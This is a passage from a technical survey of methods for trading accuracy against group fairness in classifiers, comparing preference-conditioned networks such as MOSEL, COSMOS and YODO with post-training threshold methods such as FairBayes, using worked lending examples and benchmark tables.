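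At the fair end of the line, where α = 1, the loss still gives cross-entropy and the gap equal weight, although Han and colleagues call this end the fairness optimum. To reach fairer models, the developer has to multiply the gap's weight by a constant A greater than 1 during training. Han and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5 and preferred A = 1 on the ACS income data, where larger values reduced accuracy, but 2 or more on Jigsaw. A developer may therefore need several runs to find a good range, even though each run covers a whole line.

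YODO as tested balances error against only one fairness gap, because a line has two ends. Earlier work on such subspaces, which Han and colleagues build on, extends the line to a triangle or a higher-dimensional shape with one set of weights at each corner, so each additional objective would add another full set of weights.

### MOSEL: two parts with different learning rates

Celik and colleagues divide the network in two. The early layers, with weights θ, turn x into internal features and never receive the preference. The later layers, with weights φ, turn those features and r into a score. Their method is called MOSEL, short for Multi-Objective Stackelberg Efficient Learning, and each step works as follows:

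1. Draw one r from a Dirichlet distribution for the whole batch.
2. Compute the scores and combine the losses into one number s, using r.
3. Compute the gradient of s for all the weights in a single backward pass.
4. Update φ with a small learning rate and θ with a larger one, usually ten times as large.

Both parts minimise the same loss, but at different learning rates, an idea that comes from game theory. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower makes its best response. Here φ is the leader and θ the follower. An exact version would retrain θ to its optimum after every change to φ, which would be far too slow. Giving θ a higher learning rate is meant to keep it close to that optimum instead. Celik and colleagues use this argument to show that training leads to Pareto stationary solutions, although using one θ for every preference complicates the claim.

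They tried two ways of combining the losses. MOSEL-LS uses a weighted sum. MOSEL-CS uses a smooth version of the Chebyshev maximum,

(1/τ) log[ exp(τ r₁ |L − z₁|) + exp(τ r₂ |G − z₂|) ],

where z₁ and z₂ are the lowest losses seen so far in training. This is close to the maximum when τ is large and close to an average, plus a constant, when τ is small. The paper gives τ as 0.01, which would make MOSEL-CS almost the same as MOSEL-LS. Their results differ so much that the code probably uses 1/τ where the printed formula has τ.

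The experiments leave it unclear whether the separate learning rates help. On Adult, Celik and colleagues fixed the rate for φ and varied the rate for θ. Ratios between 2 and 20 gave nearly the same hypervolume on the test data, from 0.845 to 0.853. Hypervolume fell to 0.807 at a ratio of 50 and 0.715 at 100. They did not report a ratio of 1, the control with equal rates, so the experiment shows only that too large a ratio lowers hypervolume.

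The distribution of preferences mattered much more. When Celik and colleagues made extreme preferences rarer by raising the Dirichlet parameter α (not YODO's α) from 0.5 to 1.2, MOSEL-LS's hypervolume on the training losses fell from 0.939 to 0.816 on Adult and from 0.920 to 0.164 on COMPAS. With α at 1.2, the gap on COMPAS was 0.335 at the most accurate setting and 0.324 at the fairest, so the preference hardly changed the classifier. MOSEL-CS's hypervolume also fell sharply on Adult but stayed above 0.92 on COMPAS. The parameter made little difference in Navon's image experiment, so a developer who relied on that result could end up with almost no front on a fairness problem.

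Celik and colleagues give a theoretical reason why random preferences might improve the shared layers. A feature that helps only one objective gets a strong training signal at some steps and a weak one at others, while a feature that helps both gets a steady signal. In their model of early training, these signals multiply across steps, so a feature scaled by 1.5 at one step and 0.5 at the next ends up at 0.75 of its original size, although the average factor is 1. Features that help both objectives therefore tend to outgrow the others. However, the proof assumes that both objectives depend on the same underlying set of feature directions, which Celik and colleagues say doesn't generally hold for fairness.

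Where the network is split also needs some care. In the small networks for tabular data, r enters after the first hidden layer. Moving it to just before the output left too few layers to make use of it. In the larger image networks, most split points worked about equally well, and Celik and colleagues recommend using the last 20% to 25% of the blocks for the preference part.

### Extra parameters and memory

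For images, MOSEL uses a FiLM layer at the point where the network divides. Each channel gets a scale and a shift, and each of these has one weight per objective plus a constant. With c channels and m objectives, this adds

2c(m + 1) parameters.

With two objectives, the layer has six parameters per channel, or 672 for the 112 channels of the CelebA network. That network has 17.5 million parameters, so the layer adds about 0.004%. YODO would add another 17.5 million. In the table, the figures for YODO follow from doubling the classifier, and the figure for the hypernetwork comes from Ruchte and Grabocka's experiment.

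| Design | Where the preference enters | Added for Adult (classifier of about 6,900) | Added for FairFace (classifier of 21.3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEL | Between the early and later layers | 50 | 1,536 |
| COSMOS | With the input | 120 | 6,993 |
| YODO | In every weight | about 6,900 | 21.3 million |
| Hypernetwork | In every weight | about 710,000 | not tested |

For Adult, COSMOS connects two preference numbers to 60 units in the first hidden layer, which adds 120 weights, and MOSEL connects them to 25 units in the second, which adds 50. YOTO's overhead depends on how many layers it rescales. A linear layer that turns a single λ into a scale and a shift needs four parameters per channel.

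MOSEL sometimes adds more parameters than COSMOS. On a small image classifier with 42,350 parameters, MOSEL added 4,320 and COSMOS added 708, because the features at MOSEL's split point had 720 channels. Both numbers are negligible on modern hardware. Even YODO's doubling of the parameter count matters only for large networks, and only while the user wants to keep the trade-off adjustable. A user who settles on one α can store the mixed weights and delete both original sets. With COSMOS on tabular data, a fixed preference adds a fixed amount to each first-layer unit, so the user can add that amount to the unit's constant term and return to a classifier of ordinary size.

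### MOSEL compared with COSMOS

Unlike Taufiq's group and Han's, Celik and colleagues tested their design against another preference-conditioned model. They ran MOSEL and COSMOS at the same 25 preferences, training each method five times on Adult, COMPAS, Default and FairFace. On FairFace, the models predicted gender, with race as the sensitive attribute.

They report relative hypervolume, which is the achieved hypervolume divided by that of an ideal classifier with the lowest observed error and no gap. The reference point is slightly worse than the worst result of any method. The figures below use error rates and equal-opportunity gaps on test data, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

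| Relative hypervolume | MOSEL-LS | MOSEL-CS | COSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.849 ± 0.012 | 0.776 ± 0.015 | 0.830 ± 0.010 |
| COMPAS | 0.568 ± 0.008 | 0.560 ± 0.005 | 0.567 ± 0.019 |
| Default | 0.922 ± 0.014 | 0.897 ± 0.024 | 0.905 ± 0.016 |
| FairFace | 0.701 ± 0.047 | 0.734 ± 0.042 | 0.176 ± 0.037 |

Celik and colleagues conclude that both versions of MOSEL consistently match or outperform COSMOS. The table supports this for MOSEL-LS, but MOSEL-CS was clearly worse than COSMOS on Adult. MOSEL-LS's lead on Adult was small but probably real, given the variation between runs. Its lead on Default could be due to chance, and the two methods performed equally on COMPAS.

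MOSEL-LS also gave users slightly more distinct choices on the tabular datasets. On Adult, an average of 21.2 of the 25 preferences produced models that none of the others dominated, compared with 17.4 for COSMOS. On COMPAS the averages were 14.6 and 13.6, so about two fifths of the settings were useless or redundant with either method.

The difference is large only on FairFace, where COSMOS produced an average of two non-dominated models from 25 preferences, while the two versions of MOSEL produced about 11. This difference comes more from COSMOS doing poorly than from MOSEL doing unusually well, since an ordinary classifier with adjustable thresholds scored 0.708.

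The cause of that failure is uncertain. COSMOS turns the preference into extra image channels, which must pass through a deep network pretrained on ordinary photographs, while MOSEL supplies the preference just before the last of the four main stages. This difference could explain the failure, but COSMOS also used a pretrained network on CelebA and did not fail there. Its relative hypervolume was 0.536, between 0.531 for MOSEL-LS and 0.556 for MOSEL-CS. However, the CelebA task traded off accuracy on two labels, goatee and mustache, which conflict much less than accuracy and fairness do.

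The comparison also changed several things at once, since MOSEL has no cosine term, receives the preference later and uses different learning rates. On Adult, its early layers started with a learning rate of 0.01, ten times that of COSMOS. Celik and colleagues chose MOSEL's rates by hypervolume on validation data but took COSMOS's settings for the tabular datasets from the original paper, so some of MOSEL's small lead on Adult may come from tuning. To find out which change matters on FairFace, one could train COSMOS with the preference entering at MOSEL's split point and change nothing else.

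## Can movable thresholds on an ordinary classifier do the same job?

The designs above build the trade-off into the network during training. Post-processing instead moves the thresholds of an ordinary classifier. In the version Hardt and colleagues proposed together with equalized odds, the decision depends only on the score, the person's group and possibly a random draw. If two movable thresholds reach the whole front, there is little reason to train a preference-conditioned model.

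### The best fair classifier

Under demographic parity, the most accurate classifier for any given gap follows a short formula. Let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of the population, and suppose group A has the higher acceptance rate. The lender minimises

error + t × (acceptance rate of A − acceptance rate of B),

where t is the amount of error the lender will accept per unit of gap. Consider an applicant who repays with probability η and makes up a tiny fraction m of the population. Accepting this applicant changes the error by m(1 − 2η), as in the lending example. It also raises the acceptance rate of the applicant's own group by m/p, where p is that group's share. The total change is m(1 − 2η + t/p_A) for someone in group A and m(1 − 2η − t/p_B) for someone in group B. The lender should accept whenever the change is negative:

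- group A: accept if η > 1/2 + t/(2p_A)
- group B: accept if η > 1/2 − t/(2p_B)

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) proved in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* that every classifier with the lowest error for a given limit on the gap has this form, possibly with a lottery for applicants exactly at a threshold.

In the lending example, each group is half the population, so the thresholds are 0.5 + t for A and 0.5 − t for B. Setting t = 0.1 lowers B's threshold to 0.4, the level of its middle band. A's threshold rises to 0.6, but A's decisions don't change because its strong applicants repay with probability 0.8. Setting t = 0.2 lowers B's threshold to 0.3, the level of its lowest band, and accepting one in five of that band at random gives parity. These two values of t are also the slopes of the example's front, where error rises by 0.1 and then 0.2 percentage points for each 0.01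 reduction in the gap.

The number t therefore controls the trade-off, as the preference does in a conditioned model. It equals r₂/r₁, the weight on the gap relative to the weight on error. The values t = 0.1 and t = 0.2 correspond to the weights of 0.09 and 0.17 at which the weighted sum switched from one lending rule to the next. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) confirms that varying t alone yields the best classifiers, although there is generally more than one optimal way to treat people exactly at a threshold.

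When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's threshold moves further. If group B were 10% of the population, t = 0.05 would lower its threshold to 0.25 and raise A's only to 0.53. One more acceptance changes a small group's rate more than a large group's, so the same number of mistakes narrows the gap more when they are made in the smaller group.

*FairRR* (2024) gives a similar formula for equal opportunity alongside the one for parity. Let q_A and q_B be the shares of the whole population who belong to each group and would repay. The thresholds simplify to q_A/(2q_A − t) and q_B/(2q_B + t). In the lending example, q_A is 0.30 and q_B is 0.235. As t rises, B's threshold falls to its middle band at about t = 0.12. A's threshold rises to 0.8 at t = 0.225, when B's is still 0.34. On the equal-opportunity front, the lender therefore refuses strong applicants in group A before accepting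 anyone from B's lowest band.

If the scores equal the true probabilities, moving t traces the entire true front, and no preference-conditioned model can improve on it. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) extends the theory to equalized odds, which limits two gaps at once. A conditioned model can beat thresholds only if the ordinary classifier's probabilities are inaccurate or if the lender can't use group-specific thresholds.

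### Finding t with FairBayes

A user usually wants to set a limit on the gap and has no reason to care about t. FairBayes, the algorithm in the 2022 paper by Zeng and colleagues, converts one into the other:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to estimate η, with the group as one of its inputs.
2. Measure the gap with both thresholds at one half, and stop if it is within the limit.
3. Otherwise, search for the t closest to zero that meets the limit.

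Raising t can only lower A's acceptance rate and raise B's, so a binary search can find t by repeatedly testing the midpoint of a range and keeping the half that must contain the answer. Suppose the lender's limit is 0.05 and the range is 0 to 0.5. At t = 0.25 the lender accepts everyone in group B, and A's rate minus B's is −0.40, so t is too high. At 0.125 and then at 0.1875 the difference is 0.10, so t is too low. The search closes in on 0.2, where the difference jumps from 0.10 to −0.40 because fifty identical applicants share one score. Accepting one in ten of them by lottery brings the difference to 0.05. When scores vary continuously, the difference doesn't jump, and twenty halvings locate t to within a millionth.

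Testing a set of thresholds only requires counting the scores above each one. On Adult, FairBayes took about 67 seconds to produce a curve with 50 limits. Two methods that train a new model for each setting took 1,415 and 2,279 seconds for ten settings. FairBayes also kept the average gap close to the limit. For limits of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, the average gaps were 0.003, 0.040, 0.078 and 0.116. With the limit at zero, its accuracy was 83.2%.

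Zeng and his co-authors also tested FairBayes on synthetic data whose true front they could calculate. It was within 0.2 percentage points of the best possible accuracy at all four parity limits they tabulated. The classifier was a logistic regression, which has exactly the right form for those data, so the result confirms the method only when the probabilities are easy to learn.

Thresholds apply only when a score leads to a yes-or-no decision. A hospital may instead use risk scores to decide which patients to see first. For such uses, *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shifts the scores of an adjustable top-scoring share of the disadvantaged group towards the other group's scores. Like movable thresholds, this gives the user one setting and needs no retraining, but it balances ranking quality against fairness between groups in the ranking.

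### Eleven thousand models

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) makes the strongest experimental case for thresholds. Hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on the post-processing method that Hardt's group proposed in 2016. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors distorted these comparisons. Researchers usually required thresholds to close the fairness gap completely while letting rival methods leave some of it open, and they compared methods built on classifiers of different quality.

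To correct the first error, Cruz and Hardt found a way to compute the best thresholds for any permitted gap in equalized odds, which they define as the larger of the between-group differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. For each group, the pairs of rates that thresholds and lotteries can achieve form a convex region. A linear program picks one pair per group to minimize overall error, while keeping the difference between any two groups within the permitted gap for both rates.

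Their remedy for the second error is unprocessing, roughly the reverse of post-processing. Suppose a fairness method gives a model with 78% accuracy and a gap of 0.05, and an ordinary classifier has 81% accuracy and a gap of 0.30, so neither dominates the other. Unprocessing takes the fair model's scores and chooses the group thresholds that maximise accuracy, ignoring the gap. If the result is 80% accurate, the ordinary classifier has the better scores, and adjusting its thresholds to reach a gap of 0.05 will probably give a more accurate model than the fairness method did.

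Cruz and Hardt compared 20 methods, made up of four standard learning algorithms, alone or combined with five fairness methods. They trained each method with 50 random settings in each of 11 scenarios, for a total of 11,000 models. The data came from five ACS tasks and a survey of medical expenditure. In the main experiments, the sensitive attribute was race, with four groups. For each scenario, they picked the model with the highest accuracy before postprocessing, regardless of its fairness, and then adjusted its thresholds for each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01.

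In every scenario, this model matched or beat all the others at every gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The ACS tasks had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records, a fifth of them for testing, so the intervals should be narrow and a tie means the methods were close. The range of gaps was also wide enough to be a serious test, since the most accurate model on the income task had a gap of 0.38 between the four racial groups.

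The winning model was an ordinary classifier on only two of the five ACS tasks, income and health insurance. There it was a plain gradient-boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees. On the other three tasks it was gradient boosting combined with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt infer that these fairness methods had found more accurate scores, and suggest extra computing time as one possible reason, since one such method took ten times as long to train. Their result therefore supports applying thresholds to the most accurate scores available, whether or not a fairness method was used in training.

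None of the 20 methods was preference-conditioned, and the study covered no images or text. The study is still relevant to a bank that wants a conditioned model for its loan records. The conditioned designs described above are neural networks, while the most accurate model in all five main ACS scenarios used gradient boosting. The bank might therefore lose accuracy by switching to a neural network, even before it trades any accuracy for fairness.

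### When the scores leave out what fairness needs

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case where correcting a classifier after training to satisfy equalized odds leaves it no better than chance. Suppose half of all applicants repay, and group membership predicts the outcome correctly for 95% of them. Another feature, X, is correct for 90%, and among people with the same outcome it is unrelated to group. The most accurate rule ignores X, accepting everyone in one group and refusing everyone in the other, for an error rate of 5%. If the classifier outputs only this yes or no, everyone in a group gets the same output. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender must then give every applicant the same chance of acceptance, which raises the error rate to 50%. A rule that uses only X would have satisfied equalized odds with an error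 rate of 10%.

Thresholds fail here because the classifier's output doesn't retain the probabilities. In the favoured group, the true probability of repaying is 0.99 when X is favourable and 0.68 when it isn't. In the other group, the two probabilities are 0.32 and 0.01. With these probabilities, thresholds of 0.8 for the favoured group and 0.2 for the other would recover the rule that follows X. Woodworth and his co-authors accept that correction after training is optimal when the scores are the true probabilities. Sakata and Fukuchi overstate Woodworth's result when they cite it as proof that post-processing can't reach the best accuracy under equalized odds.

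In a second example, which is harder to dismiss, the model may use only one feature. It picks group membership and never learns X, even when it is trained to estimate probabilities. Correcting its predictions afterwards gives a squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a fair model that uses X. Real networks can use many features, but with limited data they also fail to learn the exact probabilities. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training has to account for fairness, although their own procedure still ends with a correction. Cruz and Hardt reply that such cases did not arise in their data, probably because gradient boosting comes close to the true probabilities on tabular data.

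A milder version of the problem can occur in the lending example. Suppose the classifier can't tell B's middle band from its lowest band and gives all 70 applicants their average probability, 0.33. The unconstrained rule refuses all of them anyway, so its error rate stays at 26.5%, and a developer who checks only the ordinary classifier's accuracy won't notice the problem. But to reach a gap of 0.10, the lender must now choose 20 of the 70 by lottery, which raises the error rate from 28.5% to 29.9%. At parity it rises from 30.5% to 31.6%. The lender still gets the requested gap, because the search measures it from the decisions, but makes more errors.

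### Knowing the group at decision time

Group thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group when making the decision. Han and colleagues give this requirement as a reason to prefer their single adjustable network. The law may also forbid using that knowledge. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction. A lower threshold for one group explicitly treats people differently, so it would be hard to defend under either law.

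A preference-conditioned model can avoid group thresholds. Its training needs the group to calculate the fairness loss, but the developer can leave the group out of the network's inputs. The model then has to work with a worse front, the best that any classifier can reach without knowing the group. The derivation above carries over to this case if one replaces the known group with its probability given the applicant's other features x:

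accept if η(x) > 1/2 + (t/2) × [P(A | x)/p_A − P(B | x)/p_B].

The 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues also covers this case. With groups of equal size and t = 0.1, someone whose features suggest an 80% chance of belonging to group A faces a threshold of 0.56, compared with 0.60 for a known member. The best rule that doesn't see the group still sets a higher bar for people who resemble members of group A. A conditioned network that learned this rule would make similar distinctions inside its weights, where they would be harder for an applicant or a court to detect. Leaving the group out of the inputs may satisfy the wording of a law without removing the different treatment the law is meant to prevent.

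Wrong group labels are also a problem. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) considers labels that have been randomly altered to protect privacy, and shows that the method of Hardt's group fails if it is applied as though these labels were correct. Suppose a quarter of the labels in each group of the lending example are wrong, and the lender applies the parity rule to the labels. It would accept 62% of group A and 52.5% of group B, a gap of 9.5 percentage points instead of zero. The paper modifies the method to correct for the errors, which restores fairness between the true groups.

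### Training features for later thresholding

Sakata and Fukuchi's own method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), combines fairness-aware training with movable thresholds. It trains a network whose features are meant to suit later thresholding, then runs the same search for t as FairBayes.

The idea comes from a formula for the accuracy a lender regains by allowing a larger gap. Relaxing the no-gap rule reverses some decisions, and each reversal lowers the expected number of mistakes by |2η − 1|. In the lending example, moving from parity to a gap of 0.10 reverses ten acceptances at η = 0.3. Each reversal prevents 0.4 expected mistakes, for a total of 4. Sakata and Fukuchi conclude that a small relaxation regains more accuracy when many people's probabilities lie close to the thresholds of the fairest rule.

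GFB therefore splits the network into two parts. The first turns a person's description into features, and the second turns those features into a score. The second part trains only to predict the outcome. The first part trains on a weighted sum of the prediction loss and a penalty for people whose scores lie between the ordinary threshold and the fairest one. Each person's penalty is the distance from their score to the fairest threshold. That threshold moves as the scores change, so the algorithm recalculates it at every step and accounts for its movement in the gradient.

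With exact probabilities, this penalty could not help, because features computed from x contain no information that x lacks. In the lending example, it would even raise the error rate at parity, because it would pull the scores of B's middle band from 0.4 towards 0.3 and make the two bands harder to tell apart. Any improvement over FairBayes must therefore come from correcting weaknesses in how an ordinary network learns.

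Sakata and Fukuchi tested GFB for demographic parity on two image and two tabular datasets. They compared it with FairBayes, YOTO, EPO search and FairBiNN, which trains some layers of a network to lower error and others to lower the parity gap. Like EPO search, FairBiNN needs a new model for each trade-off. They ran each method at ten settings, with five repetitions. The hypervolumes below use accuracy and the actual parity gap on test data, rescaled so that the extreme values found by any method are 0 and 1. The reference point lies slightly beyond the worst corner, so the hypervolume can exceed 1.

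| Hypervolume (higher is better) | CelebA | UTKFace | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO search | 0.773 ± 0.060 | 0.846 ± 0.024 | 0.724 ± 0.072 | 0.819 ± 0.060 |
| FairBiNN | 0.692 ± 0.045 | 0.888 ± 0.024 | 0.755 ± 0.055 | 0.841 ± 0.074 |
| YOTO | 0.607 ± 0.146 | 0.748 ± 0.078 | 0.649 ± 0.047 | 0.644 ± 0.133 |
| FairBayes | 0.726 ± 0.026 | 0.820 ± 0.020 | 0.785 ± 0.041 | 0.760 ± 0.084 |
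| GFB | 0.820 ± 0.005 | 0.858 ± 0.025 | 0.801 ± 0.038 | 0.816 ± 0.038 |

GFB had the highest average on CelebA and Adult. FairBiNN beat it on UTKFace and COMPAS, and EPO search beat it very narrowly on COMPAS. YOTO, the only preference-conditioned model in the comparison, scored lowest on all four datasets. Plain thresholds, with no fairness term in training, scored 0.07 to 0.14 higher than YOTO.

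GFB's advantage over plain thresholds is clearest on CelebA, where the gain was 0.094 and varied little between runs. The advantage is less certain on the tabular datasets. On Adult, the average gain was only 0.016, and the quartiles of the differences imply that FairBayes beat GFB by at least 0.027 in one of the five runs. On COMPAS, GFB's whole lead comes from two runs with large gains, and FairBayes was ahead in two others. These results are compatible with Cruz and Hardt's, since they tested only tabular data and left out COMPAS because of problems with its data.

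Sakata and Fukuchi also report an inverted hypervolume, the area between the method's points and the best corner of the graph. A setting with both low accuracy and a wide gap increases this area, so lower values are better.

| Inverted hypervolume (lower is better) | CelebA | UTKFace | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO search | 0.456 | 0.444 | 0.480 | 0.221 |
| FairBiNN | 0.383 | 0.258 | 0.351 | 0.216 |
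| YOTO | 0.322 | 0.156 | 0.431 | 0.366 |
| FairBayes | 0.262 | 0.156 | 0.253 | 0.172 |
| GFB | 0.227 | 0.101 | 0.251 | 0.140 |

GFB was best on all four datasets, though its lead over FairBayes on Adult was negligible. EPO search was worst on three of them, so some of its settings gave poor models even where its ordinary hypervolume was high. The measure is biased, because a method can score well without reaching the ends of the front. FairBiNN's curves reached smaller gaps than GFB's on UTKFace and COMPAS, and that wider range may explain part of its worse score.

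GFB took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long to train as FairBayes, and about 50 minutes on CelebA. It needs the person's group for every decision, which is also the main practical drawback of plain thresholds, and it doesn't yet handle equalized odds.

### Thresholds against MOSEL

Celik and colleagues also tested a threshold baseline alongside MOSEL and COSMOS. They trained a classifier of the same design without a fairness term, then applied the threshold method from Hardt's group. The figures are relative hypervolumes for error rates and equal-opportunity gaps on test data.

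| Relative hypervolume | Thresholds | MOSEL-LS | Non-dominated points, thresholds | Non-dominated points, MOSEL-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.618 | 0.849 | 6.2 | 21.2 |
| COMPAS | 0.645 | 0.568 | 6.2 | 14.6 |
| Default | 0.925 | 0.922 | 4.0 | 15.4 |
| FairFace | 0.708 | 0.701 | 12.2 | 10.6 |

Thresholds did clearly better than MOSEL-LS on COMPAS, much worse on Adult and equally well on the other two datasets. The COMPAS result depends on measuring actual errors and gaps. When the surrogate losses were used instead, MOSEL-LS did better, scoring 0.920 against 0.881 for thresholds.

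The Adult result probably understates what thresholds can do. Celik and colleagues chose a target true positive rate, set each group's threshold to reach it, and then varied the target. Every setting therefore aims for a gap of zero, which is the first of the two errors that Cruz and Hardt describe. None of these settings suits a lender who would accept a moderate gap in return for higher accuracy, although the ordinary classifier with its original threshold would. Celik and colleagues report that the threshold baseline's points on Adult fall in a narrow region of small gaps and high error, while MOSEL covers the whole range.

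Better thresholds seem possible on Adult even at small equal-opportunity gaps. FairBayes reached 84.9% accuracy with a gap of 0.010, whereas MOSEL-LS's fairest setting reached 78.9% with a gap of 0.009. The two groups of researchers prepared the data and trained their networks differently, so the six points do not precisely measure the difference between the methods. A direct comparison would run FairBayes on the scores from Celik's classifier, with gap limits from zero up to that classifier's original gap.

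## Why does a learned front fall short of the true one?

On Adult, MOSEL's fairest setting was about six percentage points less accurate than FairBayes at nearly the same gap. Even if differences in data preparation explain part of that distance, a learned front can clearly lie well short of what is achievable. At least five causes contribute, and they need different remedies. To separate them, fix a weight λ on the gap and let the cost of a classifier be its error plus λ times its gap, both on the full data distribution. Then compare six costs:

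- C₀: the lowest cost of any classifier, which belongs to a point on the true front
- C₁: the lowest cost within the chosen class of models
- C₂: the cost of the model in that class with the lowest surrogate loss on the full distribution
- C₃: the cost of the model in that class with the lowest surrogate loss on the training data
- C₄: the cost, at λ, of the conditioned model with the lowest average surrogate loss on the training data
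- C₅: the cost, at λ, of the conditioned model that training actually produces

The shortfall is C₅ − C₀, the sum of five steps.

| Step | Cause | Would more data remove it? | Would a larger model? | Would a better algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ − C₀ | Limited class of models | No | Yes, unless the model lacks an input it needs | No |
| C₂ − C₁ | Surrogate losses | No | No | Yes, with a closer surrogate or thresholds set after training |
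| C₃ − C₂ | Overfitting | Yes | No, and it may make things worse | Partly, by stopping training early |
| C₄ − C₃ | One set of weights for all preferences | No | Yes | Only with a design that shares less |
| C₅ − C₄ | Training that stops short of the optimum | No | Sometimes | Yes |

The first two steps can't be negative, but the other three can, because a model that fits the training data less closely sometimes does better on new people.

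### A limited class of models

Dosovitskiy (2020), in *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training*, distinguishes objectives that conflict fundamentally, such as the size of a compressed image and its quality, from those that conflict only because the model has limited capacity. In the lending example, error and the parity gap conflict fundamentally, since even a lender who knows every probability has to trade one for the other. A model too simple to distinguish group B's middle band from its lowest band adds a conflict of the second kind, which raises the error rate at a gap of 0.10 from 28.5% to 29.9%, as calculated above.

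A larger network removes this extra error if the applicants' files contain the information that separates the two bands. But if the law bars group membership from the inputs, a network of any size may fall short of the true front.

Taufiq and colleagues compared existing methods on the Adult dataset with a theoretical front for unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of classifier, and none reached it. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the class of models, because all the other causes were present too.

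### Surrogate losses

A surrogate can be at its optimum while the fairness gap hasn't moved at all. Suppose the lender's network can give each band any score, and training minimises the average cross-entropy plus λ times the absolute difference between the groups' average scores. Once λ reaches about 0.16, these scores are the best possible:

| Applicants | True probability | Best score with the penalty |
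|---|---|---|
| Group A, 60 strong | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Group A, 40 weak | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Group B, 30 strong | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Group B, 20 in the middle band | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Group B, 50 in the lowest band | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Both groups now average 0.54, so the surrogate is zero and raising λ further has no effect. But B's middle band is still below the threshold of 0.5, and no decision has changed. A user could set the preference entirely towards fairness and still get the unconstrained rule, with its parity gap of 0.30.

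More data or a larger network would not help, since training has already found the exact optimum. Lowering B's threshold to 0.48 would help, because the model would then accept the middle band and reach the point on the true front with 28.5% error and a gap of 0.10. A surrogate closer to the real decision would help too. For example, the lender could pass each score p through the logistic function of 20(p − 0.5), which rises steeply from near 0 to near 1 around the threshold. But its slope is about 4.8 at a score of 0.48 and only 0.05 at 0.80, so people whose scores are far from the threshold would hardly influence training.

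The choice of surrogate matters. Taufiq and colleagues counted how often each method's results were worse than the achievable front by more than sampling error could explain. The share was 33% for a method that penalises differences in transformed scores, 14% for one that uses the raw scores, and 3% for one that estimates the groups' rates by smoothing the distribution of scores. All three methods add a fairness penalty to ordinary training, but they may also differ in ways other than the surrogate.

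Small batches distort the surrogate further. Celik and colleagues trained on batches of 256 people and calculated the losses on each batch. About 24% of the people in Adult have high incomes, so a batch contains around 61 people who count towards equal opportunity. Suppose 10 of them are women, and scores within each sex have a standard deviation of 0.3. Even if high-earning men and women have the same mean score overall, their means in a batch will differ by about 0.08 on average. A penalty on the absolute difference will therefore usually be above zero even for a model with no overall gap. Training can reduce this penalty by making scores less varied, which may lower accuracy. Larger batches reduce the problem, but a larger dataset with the same batch size doesn't.

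### Overfitting

A network that has memorised the outcomes in its training data can look perfectly fair and accurate on that data. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with nk hidden units can exactly fit k labels for each of n training examples. The front of training losses then shrinks to a single point.

For equal opportunity, memorising one label is enough to produce this collapse. A model that reproduces every outcome accepts everyone who repaid, so its true positive rate is 100% in both groups. Its gap and its error are therefore both zero. Every preference then leads to this same model, which dominates all others on the training data.

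The results would be different for new applicants. Suppose the lender's files contain enough irrelevant detail to tell all past applicants apart, and a new applicant gets the recorded outcome of a random past applicant from the same group and band. Someone with probability η of repaying is then accepted with probability η, and the decision is wrong with probability 2η(1 − η). Across both groups, the error rate is 38.1% and the gap in true positive rates is 0.13. Accepting everyone with η above 0.5, plus B's middle band, gives about the same gap with an error rate of 28.5%.

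Demographic parity also looks too easy on the training data. The memorised outcomes have a parity gap of 0.13, because 60 people in group A repaid and 47 in group B did. The lender could close this gap by accepting 13 people from group B who didn't repay, which would give a training error of 6.5%, whereas error on the true front is never below 26.5%.

More data makes it harder for a network to memorise the training data, and makes the results of memorising less misleading. A larger network can make overfitting worse. To limit overfitting, Celik and colleagues use the hypervolume on validation data to decide when to stop training, which should help every method they compare.

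Their results don't show how much overfitting remained. On FairFace, MOSEL-LS had a relative hypervolume of 0.987 for the surrogate losses and 0.701 for test errors and gaps. On COMPAS, the figures were 0.920 and 0.568. These drops may come partly or even entirely from the change of measure, because Celik and colleagues scale each hypervolume by its own best and worst values, and they describe the surrogate losses as training losses in one place but plot them at test time in another. Isolating overfitting would require calculating the same error rates and gaps on both training and test data.

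A theorem by Taufiq and colleagues also gives reason to expect more data to help. It concerns the model with the smallest training gap among those that reach a given training accuracy. Under standard assumptions, this model's excess gap on the full distribution is, with high probability, at most of order n^(−γ), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples and γ is between 0 and ½. At γ = ½, four times as much data halves this bound. The theorem assumes the actual gap is minimized exactly, so it doesn't cover errors from using a surrogate or stopping training too soon.

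### Sharing weights between preferences

Dosovitskiy and Djolonga, in *You Only Train Once*, proved the result described above, that a large enough conditioned model loses nothing by covering every preference, except possibly at preferences that training has no chance of drawing. The proof assumes that training finds the global minimum, and it does not establish how large the model must be.

In a simple case, doubling the width is enough. Suppose a loan classifier has one hidden unit, which adds up income and home ownership in fixed proportions. The most accurate classifier needs both features, while the fairest relies almost entirely on income. The unit can't change its proportions with the preference λ, so the network can't match both classifiers. With two units, one for each feature, a FiLM layer can rescale each according to λ and produce any mixture. How much extra width a real network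 would need depends on how much the useful features differ between preferences.

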